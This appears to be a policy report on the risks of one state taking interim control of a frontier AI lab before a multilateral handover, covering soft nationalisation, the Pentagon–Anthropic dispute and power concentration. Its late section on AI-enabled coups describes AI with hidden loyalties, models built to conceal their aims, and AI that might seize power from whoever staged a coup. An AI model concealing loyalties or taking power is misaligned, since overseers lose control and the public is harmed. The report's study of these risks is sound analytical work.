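# The risks of one government controlling a frontier AI lab before an international handover

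## What interim control by one state means

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI systems. Some writers on AI policy expect a government to take charge of one or more of these companies before the systems grow powerful enough to upset the balance of power between states. Others want several countries to govern such systems jointly. If the two ideas are combined, one government takes control first and later passes it to a group of states. Interim custody is the period before that handover, and the custodian state is the government in control during it. The worry is that a government that gains unusual power for a limited time may use that power to avoid giving it up.

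### The basic terms

A frontier AI lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable general AI models. Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) can run the model. A lab also writes a model specification, which states how the model should behave and whose instructions it should follow, and trains the model to comply with it. This training works imperfectly, but authority over the specification still matters a great deal because a person who can amend it can try to change whom the model obeys.

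Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks people can do. Definitions vary in how capable the AI must be, so a promise to hand over control "after AGI" would take effect at different times depending on the definition used. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, adds that the AI must do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, requires only that AI can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task" in its *2024 Report to Congress*. That is close to superintelligence, the usual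 term for AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

Progress might speed up sharply once AI systems do most AI research themselves, because a lab's models would produce better models, which would then do faster research. This process is called an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a project that reached superintelligence well ahead of everyone else could hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The project might then give power back, for instance by releasing the weights, but "that would be the project's choice". Forethought does not claim to know how fast or how concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, only that nobody can rule out the extreme case. Two years is a short time to have custody of an ordinary industry, but an intelligence explosion during those two years could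 settle who governs afterwards.

Ownership, which is what nationalisation ordinarily gives the state, is a poor guide to control of an AI lab. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* emphasises custody, release authority, access and final decision rights, and places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum. Much of that continuum is soft nationalisation, in which government control grows through contracts, rules, access rights or shares, without full ownership. In this report, a handover means transferring real decision power over the lab and its models to a multilateral body, which a change of shareholder alone does not achieve.

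### Four stages, from company to coalition

In this sequence, one government takes control of a private lab, negotiates with other states, and then transfers the lab to multilateral control. Five things can change hands along the way, together or separately.

| Stage | Ownership | Weights | Compute | Staff | Authority over the model specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab | Founders and investors | Company servers | The company's own or rented data centres | Company employees | Executives and board |
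| Control by one government | Private or state | Secure sites under state protection | Data centres with state priority and guards | Vetted researchers, some at secure sites | The government, directly or through the company |
| Negotiation | No change | No change | No change, apart from growth | No change | The custodian state, while others bargain for a share |
| Multilateral control | Member states, or companies under contract to them | Joint custody among members | Sites in several countries | Recruits from several countries | A vote of the members |

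Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known description of government control in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. In his account, ownership changes least. The leading labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and the Pentagon works with the resulting organization much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location and accepts extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The government also guards the data centres.

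One government keeps control of the lab while other states negotiate the handover. The lab continues its work, and that government's position strengthens as the models improve.

Multilateral control could take many forms. In one, proposed by MacAskill, the weights would be encrypted and split among the founding countries, and half of the data centres would be outside the United States. These physical arrangements matter because copying the weights leaves the original intact. A state with interim control could give an international body a full copy, keep its own, and continue training within its borders, so the handover would transfer very little beyond legal title.

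### Three kinds of custody

In planned custody, a law or agreement specifies the holder, the purpose and the end date before the government takes control. The closest written model is Forethought's call for an "explicitly interim" arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. The precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. But Forethought's model is for a coalition of democracies that governs the project from the start, so it applies to a single state only by analogy.

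In crisis custody, a government takes control after a theft, an attack or a sudden jump in capability, and makes at most a vague promise to share control once things are safe. Forethought expects that if a private company gets to AGI first, the government will intervene and the result will be a state project "set up in haste and without multilateral involvement". Aschenbrenner likewise thinks a government that steps in at the very end will face far more chaos than one that starts a couple of years early. The Cairo Review lists shocks that could lead Washington or Beijing to seize labs outright, including a catastrophic cyber or biological incident, a major military crisis, and a government's discovery that it can no longer see what its labs are doing.

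A government can also gain control gradually, without anyone calling it custody. It asks for test results, then for early access to models, then for a say over releases, while the company stays in private hands. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026, after Washington's disputes with Anthropic over military use and model access, that soft nationalisation was already under way in the United States but formal nationalisation was not close. It calls the Chinese version steering. Beijing can use procurement, licensing, compute allocation and party channels to make a private lab serve as a national asset, and it has reason to avoid seizing the lab because that could drive away the engineers who make it valuable.

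Gradual control is the kind for which there is already evidence, and it is the hardest to end because nobody has promised to end it. A planned arrangement at least gives courts, legislators and foreign governments a text to hold the custodian to, but the text's force depends on the country. In the United States, the courts and Congress could hold the government to a statute with an end date, if they were willing to act. In China, the party leadership stands above both the legislature and the courts, so a written end date would bind it only as far as it wished.

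### The case for a government stepping in

Security-minded authors stress theft most as a reason for government control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how Washington might set up and protect such a programme, says all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party). Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot withstand a full Chinese espionage effort, and that this is nearly enough by itself to justify a government project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites a more measured finding from the RAND Corporation that preventing well-resourced states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help.

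A government can help a lab with security without controlling it, though. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), note that a government could provide or require strong security at several companies at once, and that a single national project would be a more valuable target for thieves and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. The evidence on theft is a good reason for state help with security but a weaker reason for state control.

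A second argument for a single project is that it would have no domestic rivals. Companies that fear losing to one another have a reason to rush past safety problems, and Aschenbrenner expects that pressure to be worst during an intelligence explosion, when a pause would require rival labs to coordinate. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would reduce this pressure, but they think the benefit is smaller than it looks. Regulation could restrain the race between companies, and competition also rewards firms that expose a rival's flaws or publish safety research. China might also respond to an American merger with one of its own, and the race would then continue between governments.

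Control would also let a government slow AI development. If it pooled the country's compute, its project might gain a longer lead over foreign competitors, and it could use part of that lead to pause. MacAskill thinks that the ability to stop for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, though he would give it to an international project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider an American national project too dangerous to pursue, but they grant that centralised development could make a later halt simpler because fewer developers would have to agree to it. The government might not want to halt, however. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find a pause harder to defend.

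Another argument for state control is legitimacy. Aschenbrenner wants a "sane chain of command" in which no chief executive or nonprofit board has sole command of what he expects to be the most powerful military weapon. Governments, he argues, have checks that have been used for centuries, including constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders. Forethought similarly argues that corporate governance was not designed to hold political power. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that society should make decisions about frontier risks through representative government, although the federal legal framework it asks for falls far short of a government takeover.

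Calls for public ownership also come from other political camps. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into government agencies, with research modeled on the national laboratories and compute run as a utility like water or electricity. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that every revolution in communications technology brings the same demand for central management.

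The argument from legitimacy depends on a custodian that answers to voters and courts, so it does not apply to China. The arguments about theft and racing, however, would support Chinese custody as much as American custody. Even a fair American election gives people in other countries no say, though they would also live with the results.

None of these considerations requires one government to act alone, and most would support a coalition equally well. But a single state can act faster, because it already has the police, the budget and the jurisdiction. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, judges binding and enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" for now, and thinks progress may have to wait until the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. People who would prefer multilateral control may therefore get national control first, with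 a promise of multilateral control later.

### From a "Manhattan Project" to time-bound governance

In *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI programme, which he called The Project, by 2027 or 2028. He offered this more as a forecast than a recommendation. His plan included a close alliance of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic research. A wider group of states, "under a US-led umbrella", would receive peaceful benefits in exchange for not building superintelligence themselves. He set no date for the United States to give up the lead.

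That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally adopted the idea, asking Congress in the first of its ten key recommendations to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch broad multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating" so that the project received national priority. All 12 commissioners voted to submit the report. The recommendation does not call for seizing a company, set an end date or provide for a transfer to other states. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the method largely to the executive branch. The wartime comparison conveyed urgency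 and scale but left it largely unclear who would end up in control.

In 2025, Barnett and Scher listed war, loss of control over the AI and an authoritarian power grab among the possible failures of such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing the same year, took no position on whether Washington should centralise development but advised any such project to plan from its first day for what follows AGI. In January 2026 Forethought went further and argued for governance with a time limit, reasoning that people today would do a bad job of designing permanent institutions for a world with superintelligence, and would do better later, with more thought and help from AI. MacAskill accordingly describes the terms of his draft treaty, part of the same series, as interim.

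Few works study the period before a handover. In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson thought that even the simpler question of whether to have one Western project or several lacked detailed analysis. Barnett and Scher devote part of their research agenda to how an American project would end. Forethought presents *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) as work in progress, most of it from a line of research it does not plan to continue. Much of the argument about interim control therefore comes from studies of centralised projects in general. Those studies apply well to the months or years when one government is in charge, but they are less helpful on how a handover deadline would affect that government. It might behave with more restraint because it expects to give up the lab, or it might hurry to use the lab while it can.

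Whether such a plan makes sense depends on two questions. The first is whether custody by one state adds risk compared with the realistic alternatives, such as regulated private labs, several competing projects or a coalition from the start. The second is whether anyone can make the handover happen, since the custodian may by then be stronger than everyone it promised to share with. If the handover is unlikely, temporary custody needs the same justification as permanent control.

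## How a government gains control of an AI company

Soft nationalisation would let a government take control of a frontier AI lab's main decisions one at a time: how it trains its models, who may use them and when it releases them. Analysts who expect this route think Washington would treat full ownership as a last resort. Some leading labs belong to the world's largest corporations, and their research would be hard to separate from the rest of the business. A takeover would also weaken the domestic competition that has helped keep American labs ahead, and shareholders would fight it. A combination of lesser powers could meet most of the government's security concerns with far fewer of these problems. The government would start using another of those powers with each new fear, whether of theft, a cyberattack or a Chinese advance.

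A useful test of whether a government controls an AI lab is whether the lab can still refuse a government request and stay in business. A ministry does not control a company just by buying its software, and regulators constantly inspect aircraft makers without anyone calling those firms nationalised.

The table lists the main instruments under American law, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order does not hold for every company. One that depends on military sales would suffer more from exclusion than from selling the state a small stake.

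| Instrument | What the state gains | Legal basis | Who can contest it | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Use of models on negotiated terms | Ordinary purchasing law | The company, by refusing to sign | Usually fixed |
| Early access to models | Knowledge of capabilities before release | Executive order and company consent | The company, by declining | None until a president revokes the order |
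| Security clearances | A say over who does classified work | Executive authority over secrets | Companies and staff, with little help from courts | Open-ended, subject to review |
| Export controls | Power to keep chips, money and weights in the country | Export law and emergency economic powers | Companies in court; Congress, by changing the law | Emergencies lapse each year unless the president renews them |
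| Supply-chain designation | Exclusion of a company from defence work | Procurement security statutes | The company, in court | Open-ended in Anthropic's case |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for state orders, perhaps compelled service | A 1950 statute | The company in court; Congress, at renewal | Most powers lapse unless Congress renews them |
| Equity or golden share | Income, votes or a veto | Purchase, gift or a new tax | Shareholders and Congress | None until the state sells |
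| Monopoly of compute | Power to decide who can train frontier models | Priority orders in part; probably a new law for the whole | Chip makers, cloud companies and rival labs | Whatever the law sets |
| Full ownership | All the company's formal decision rights | Act of Congress, with compensation | Owners, in court | None unless the act sets one |

### Contracts, clearances and early access

Anthropic voluntarily gave the American government extensive access to its AI model, Claude, before the two fell out. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the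 company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But once Claude ran inside government systems, the company could not enforce those limits technically or see directly how the department used the model, so it could rely only on its contract.

Governments can also use security clearances to shape a lab's research teams without appointing anyone to them. A lab that wants classified work must let the government decide which employees may do it, and American courts have traditionally left such decisions to the executive branch.

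Early access gives the government information about a model before the public gets it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, after pulling an earlier version in May. According to The Cairo Review, the order lets labs volunteer to give the government access for 30 days before release, with classified benchmarks and protection for confidential information. It creates no licensing requirement and no power to stop a release. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that OpenAI confirmed it would comply, and includes reactions from policy analysts. Dean Ball thought the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime" and objected that the administration had classified the details of how the voluntary system would work. Dave Kasten called the 30 days a reasonable compromise but saw a gap around internal use,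 since Anthropic had released its Mythos model to its own staff about a month before the government knew of it. That gap would matter most in an intelligence explosion, when a lab could gain more from using a model internally than from selling it.

The voluntary label may also understate the pressure on companies. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation around major launches. It also describes a dispute over Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 after learning, reportedly from Amazon Web Services, of a possible "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. Cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision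 together, and it remained unclear who had the authority to make it. The government briefly had power over the model's release, with no settled procedure for using or contesting that power.

Congress could supply a procedure. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, $100 million a year. The centre would license independent auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditor's advice, though a Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years. In a policy blueprint published the same week,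 OpenAI accepted mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models but rejected any power to "approve or block deployments".

Three later proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, go further. Their measures include government evaluators inside AI companies and a power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. A statutory power to block releases would be stronger than anything in the June order, but it would also include published criteria and a way to challenge decisions in court, which the Fable 5 restriction apparently lacked.

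### The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the US Department of War asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar language into all the department's AI contracts.

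At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on the 26th. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

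Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. She also held that the designation violated 10 U.S.C. § 3252, one of the two statutes, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by contractors. Her evidence included an email that Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Anthropic the day after the department finalised the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin granted an injunction against the measures but left the department free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from another supplier.

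The federal appeals court in Washington has so far sided with the government on the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the court refused to suspend the designation, which it thought carried a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September it upheld the exclusion, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

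Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 Act, although Lin has ruled the wider boycott unlawful.

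The department has a serious argument as a customer. Thayer (2026) makes it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But a buyer can solve that problem by choosing another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many. The contested measures went further and threatened the company's other business. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that they would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

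The designation has so far worked poorly as a way of gaining control. Anthropic kept its two limits, and Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with the company on Mythos in sensitive settings. Exclusion can punish a lab, but it does not give the state a model or a say in how the lab trains one. The effect on other companies may be larger. Anthropic warns in its petition that the September decision leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A rival that watched the dispute might accept the Pentagon's next contract clause without contesting it, in which case no court would examine that choice.

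### From compelled service to ownership

The Defense Production Act comes closer to letting the government command a company. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and it lets the government make a company fill government orders before those of other customers. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Hegseth threatened to go much further and use it to dictate a company's terms of service.

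It is unclear whether the Act lets the government force a lab to change how its model behaves. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former member of a frontier lab's technical staff, considers models that refuse certain requests because of how the lab trained them. To remove the refusals, the lab would have to make a new model, and it is uncertain whether existing law lets the government compel a company to create a product that does not exist. A forced change to a model's behaviour might also raise constitutional objections. If the government could compel such changes, it would gain authority over the model specification, which is more useful to a custodian state than having its orders filled first. The Act would still not give it ownership. The Act's provisions for seizing property have expired, according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave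 the US*.

Proposals for the government to own shares in AI companies became prominent in mid-2026. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to tax the major AI companies by taking 50% of their stock and putting it in a sovereign wealth fund. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly suggested to Trump that OpenAI could give up shares voluntarily. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that by 2 July Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company contribute 5% of its equity.

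Nothing had come of this by the autumn. On 1 October, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Trump had ruled out nationalising the labs but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that". Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in the company.

A government's control over a lab would depend more on the rights attached to its stake than on the stake's size. An ordinary 5% stake would bring the Treasury income but very little control. A golden share, a special class of stock that carries a veto over major decisions, could give the state far more power even if it were worth almost nothing. A large stake could still complicate a handover, because the government would have a financial reason to keep the lab. Trump already defends the government's 10% stake in the chip maker Intel by citing the roughly $60 billion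 he says it has made.

A government that controlled compute could decide which labs stay at the frontier. Officials could press chip suppliers to serve a favoured lab first, or even seize a working data centre and give it to another company. jhallard estimates that redirected chip orders would take months or years to have an effect, whereas a lab able to run an existing data centre could use it within weeks. The priority rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024 would be a modest form of this power. A state monopoly on frontier training would be an extreme form, because dissatisfied researchers would have no other domestic lab to join.

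Full ownership faces the highest legal barrier in the United States. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and Redwood Research reads the precedents as still requiring Congress's consent. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate the owners, which would be enormously expensive given that Transformer put Anthropic's valuation at $900 billion in June. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, which the Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning.

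### Steering in China

The Chinese state already uses more of these instruments. It can review a company's cybersecurity, require it to register its models, set rules for its data and issue informal administrative guidance. SASAC, the agency that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises, is pressing them to invest in computing capacity and support shared AI projects with other firms. The current five-year plan calls for government purchases of computing services, model evaluation and national monitoring. A private lab that depends on this infrastructure has a strong reason to cooperate even if no official orders it to.

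The Chinese state's control over AI labs has limits, some of them self-imposed. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy, and official plans stress pay, mobility and access to compute for AI researchers. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American labs already supply the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. It expects Beijing to consider stronger measures if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, or in a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, the state would probably begin with tighter licensing, a larger party presence inside the company and compulsory access to its models. This is one analyst's reading of official policy, and outsiders can see little of the communication between the party and a lab's managers.

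The Chinese Communist Party has continuous influence over private companies, so its control of an AI company might have no visible beginning. A foreign government waiting for a nationalisation decree could wait for years while the party was already making all the company's important decisions. A Chinese company that objected could not expect a judge to rule against the country's leadership the way Judge Lin ruled against Hegseth.

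### Can a lab be seized intact, or leave?

A government that seized a lab might get the equipment but lose the organisation that made the lab valuable. jhallard argues that frontier research depends on unwritten knowledge spread among a small number of specialists. Many of them are already rich enough to quit, and California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Meta hired leading researchers from rival labs for tens of millions of dollars each, but by early 2026 it had not returned to the frontier.

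In jhallard's scenario, government coercion first slows the lab's work. A few senior researchers leave, the remaining teams reorganise, and investors begin to worry about political risk. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and more classified work, which divides the staff between those with clearances and those without. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier. Seizing a single model would not help the government for long, because competitors would overtake it within a quarter.

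A frontier lab would have great trouble moving abroad to escape government control. Redwood Research says that the president can block exports of AI chips under existing regulations and, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, can freeze assets and stop transactions that involve foreign interests. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. Smuggling the chips out would be difficult because smugglers move a few thousand at a time and a lab would have to move millions. The lab would also lose American investors and banks, and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. Redwood Research concludes that stopping a lab from leaving is much easier than nationalising it, and that threats to relocate therefore carry little weight.

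These arguments are compatible because one concerns people and the other concerns assets. The state can hold the chips, the money and the weights, but it cannot make a researcher work hard on a project she dislikes. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their private wealth. The government therefore has a reason to prefer gradual control, since people are less likely to resign if their salaries, their colleagues and the company's name stay the same and no single event prompts them to go.

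The Anthropic dispute offers only weak evidence for jhallard's spiral. The company's valuation rose during the dispute, as the government's lawyers pointed out in court. Judge Lin answered that her preliminary injunction had blocked the measures during that time, so nobody yet knows how investors would react if no court restrained the government.

The objection may also weaken as AI improves. Transformer reported in June that, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Writing code is only part of research, and choosing experiments may depend on human judgement for longer. But if models come to do most of the research, a government with the weights and enough compute will need fewer willing experts. Staff departures would then restrain a custodian state less during an intelligence explosion, when restraint is most important. If human expertise remains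 essential, however, a later handover becomes harder, because a multilateral body could receive the weights and still lack the people who know how to train the next model.

### Control without a founding act

When a government gains control gradually through contracts, designations and informal requests, no single provision sets when that control ends or who takes over, and no official is responsible for assessing the powers together. Each has its own legal basis and timetable. Anthropic's 2025 agreement had a two-year term, while an executive order lasts until a president revokes it. Emergency economic powers depend on a declaration that expires after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one concerning Iran every year since 1979.

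An international body could receive shares or a copy of the weights, but it could not invoke the Defense Production Act or grant American security clearances. Even after a formal transfer, the United States would keep legal authority over every employee, bank account and data centre within its borders. Congress would have to restrict these powers for a handover to be real, and it would first have to recognise how they had combined to give the executive control.

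Piecemeal control has the advantage of being easier to undo than outright nationalisation. The company keeps its board and shareholders, a court can strike down a single measure, and a new president can cancel an order on the first day in office. But undoing all of these measures would return control to the companies' owners and a few boards in California, without giving any other country a vote.

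## How control by one government concentrates power

Power concentrates when fewer people can check whoever is in charge. Taking a lab away from its executives does not do this by itself, because it only changes who is in charge. In a study for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson identify three changes that would concentrate power if a single project replaced all the frontier labs in the West. The project would have no Western rivals, everyone outside it would have less access to advanced AI, and it would work much more closely with the government. They wrote about the United States, but merging China's labs would probably have similar effects, though those labs are already less independent of the state.

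### What disappears with the other labs

Competing labs have a reason to expose one another's flaws, and they have to convince customers that their AI does not serve only its developer. A single project would have more resources than any earlier lab, and Hadshar and Davidson expect that few people outside it would have both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice.

How much of this check remains depends on what the government takes. If it takes one lab and leaves the others in business, researchers at the other labs can still test the government's public claims, and those labs may overtake the one it controls. If it also diverts the other labs' chips or forbids them to train frontier models, most of the people who understand the technology will work for the custodian state or be out of work.

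Competition also spreads access to AI. A company with rivals has to sell good models soon, widely and at a reasonable price, whereas a monopoly can keep its best models for itself. A government that took control because it feared theft would have a further reason to withhold them. Other people would then lose access to comparable AI for their own defence. With models close to the government's, an opposition party could check official claims, a court could review large amounts of evidence, and a newspaper could protect its sources from hackers. Hadshar and Davidson think losing access would greatly weaken everyone outside the project, because the systems they have in mind are far more useful than today's chatbots.

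A single project would have closer ties to the state because a president has limited attention and can work much more closely with one project than with several. The project would gain resources that no company has, and the government would gain influence over the project, but each would lose the other as an independent critic. A private lab can refuse a government's demand, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and a government can investigate a private lab without admitting fault. Once the government runs the lab, a scandal there embarrasses the same officials who decide whether to investigate.

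Rules could partly make up for the lost competition. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be weaker than competition. Labs with rivals share their models to avoid losing business, but a monopoly shares them only while policy requires it, and the government can change the policy. They are unsure how much a state project would concentrate power overall. If one company was going to pull far ahead anyway, the project would add less concentration than it seems to.

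### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and cyberattack, which was well beyond the systems of April 2025. It identifies three risk factors, each of which is affected differently by government control of a lab: AI that openly obeys an office-holder, AI with hidden loyalties, and powerful AI that only a few people can use.

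A leader could demand obedient AI without planning a coup. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but give no clear guidance on which takes priority. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said he could not be confident that a line-by-line reading of the US Constitution would rule out such an army, though he thought the army would violate the document's intent.

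Custody raises the risk of concentrated power because it gives the government authority over the model specification. A government that buys AI from an independent lab has to bargain over whom the model obeys, and the lab may refuse or make the demand public, whereas a government with custody can order the lab to change the specification. On the other hand, custody makes it harder for the lab's chief executive to build AI that obeys him, and a legislature might insist on approving the specification of a public project.

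Progress in alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend, does not remove this danger, because a would-be autocrat needs AI that reliably does what he wants. Davidson and colleagues think that if the AI only seems reliable, a coup might still succeed, and the AI might then take power from the person who staged it.

An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Researchers have already built models that conceal their aims, though Davidson and colleagues described this deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. They think lab executives are the people most likely to give an AI a hidden loyalty. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state might not need to hide the loyalty, because a head of state has enough political power to demand it openly.

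State security could therefore lower this risk a little by making it harder for executives to tamper with models. But if the government controlled the only frontier project, a hidden loyalty in a model would be harder to find. Outside experts would be too far behind to audit the project properly, and its internal audits would rely on AI that might itself have the hidden loyalty. Every ministry and military unit would depend on the same supplier, so a single compromised model could affect all of them.

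Exclusive access matters so much because the AI workforce could be very large. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will have enough compute by 2030 for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies at human speed. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an American worker, so the copies would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. Research and development worldwide employs the equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers. The project would therefore control a workforce equivalent to a quarter of that at the low end and 2,500 times that at the high end. Davidson and colleagues find the high end more plausible, but the range is wide mainly because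 the inputs are so uncertain.

A company has exclusive access to its newest models by default, while a head of state has to intervene in their development to get it, for example by taking custody of the lab. Custody raises the risk of concentrated power if the leader limits the best models to a few trusted officials. It could lower that risk if the law gave legislators, auditors and several parts of the government the same access as the leader, because under private control a few executives may be the only people able to use those models. Exclusive access can also worsen the other dangers, since a leader could ask the AI how to get obedient systems into the army or which officials to replace first.

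### People who can refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, obey it slowly or tell a journalist about it. If AI replaces them, the leader no longer needs their consent. Refusal also affects whether other people expect a coup to succeed. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe it will, since nobody wants to be on the losing side. A tenth of an army can win if the rest think everyone else has accepted the new leader. An officer who openly refuses shows the others that the outcome is still undecided.

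South Korea came close to losing its democracy on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly had a constitutional right to demand that he lift it, so he needed to prevent a vote. The Constitutional Court later found that he had told commanders to "break down the door and pull out those inside" (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). Yoon denied ordering troops to drag lawmakers out (Taipei Times, 2025).

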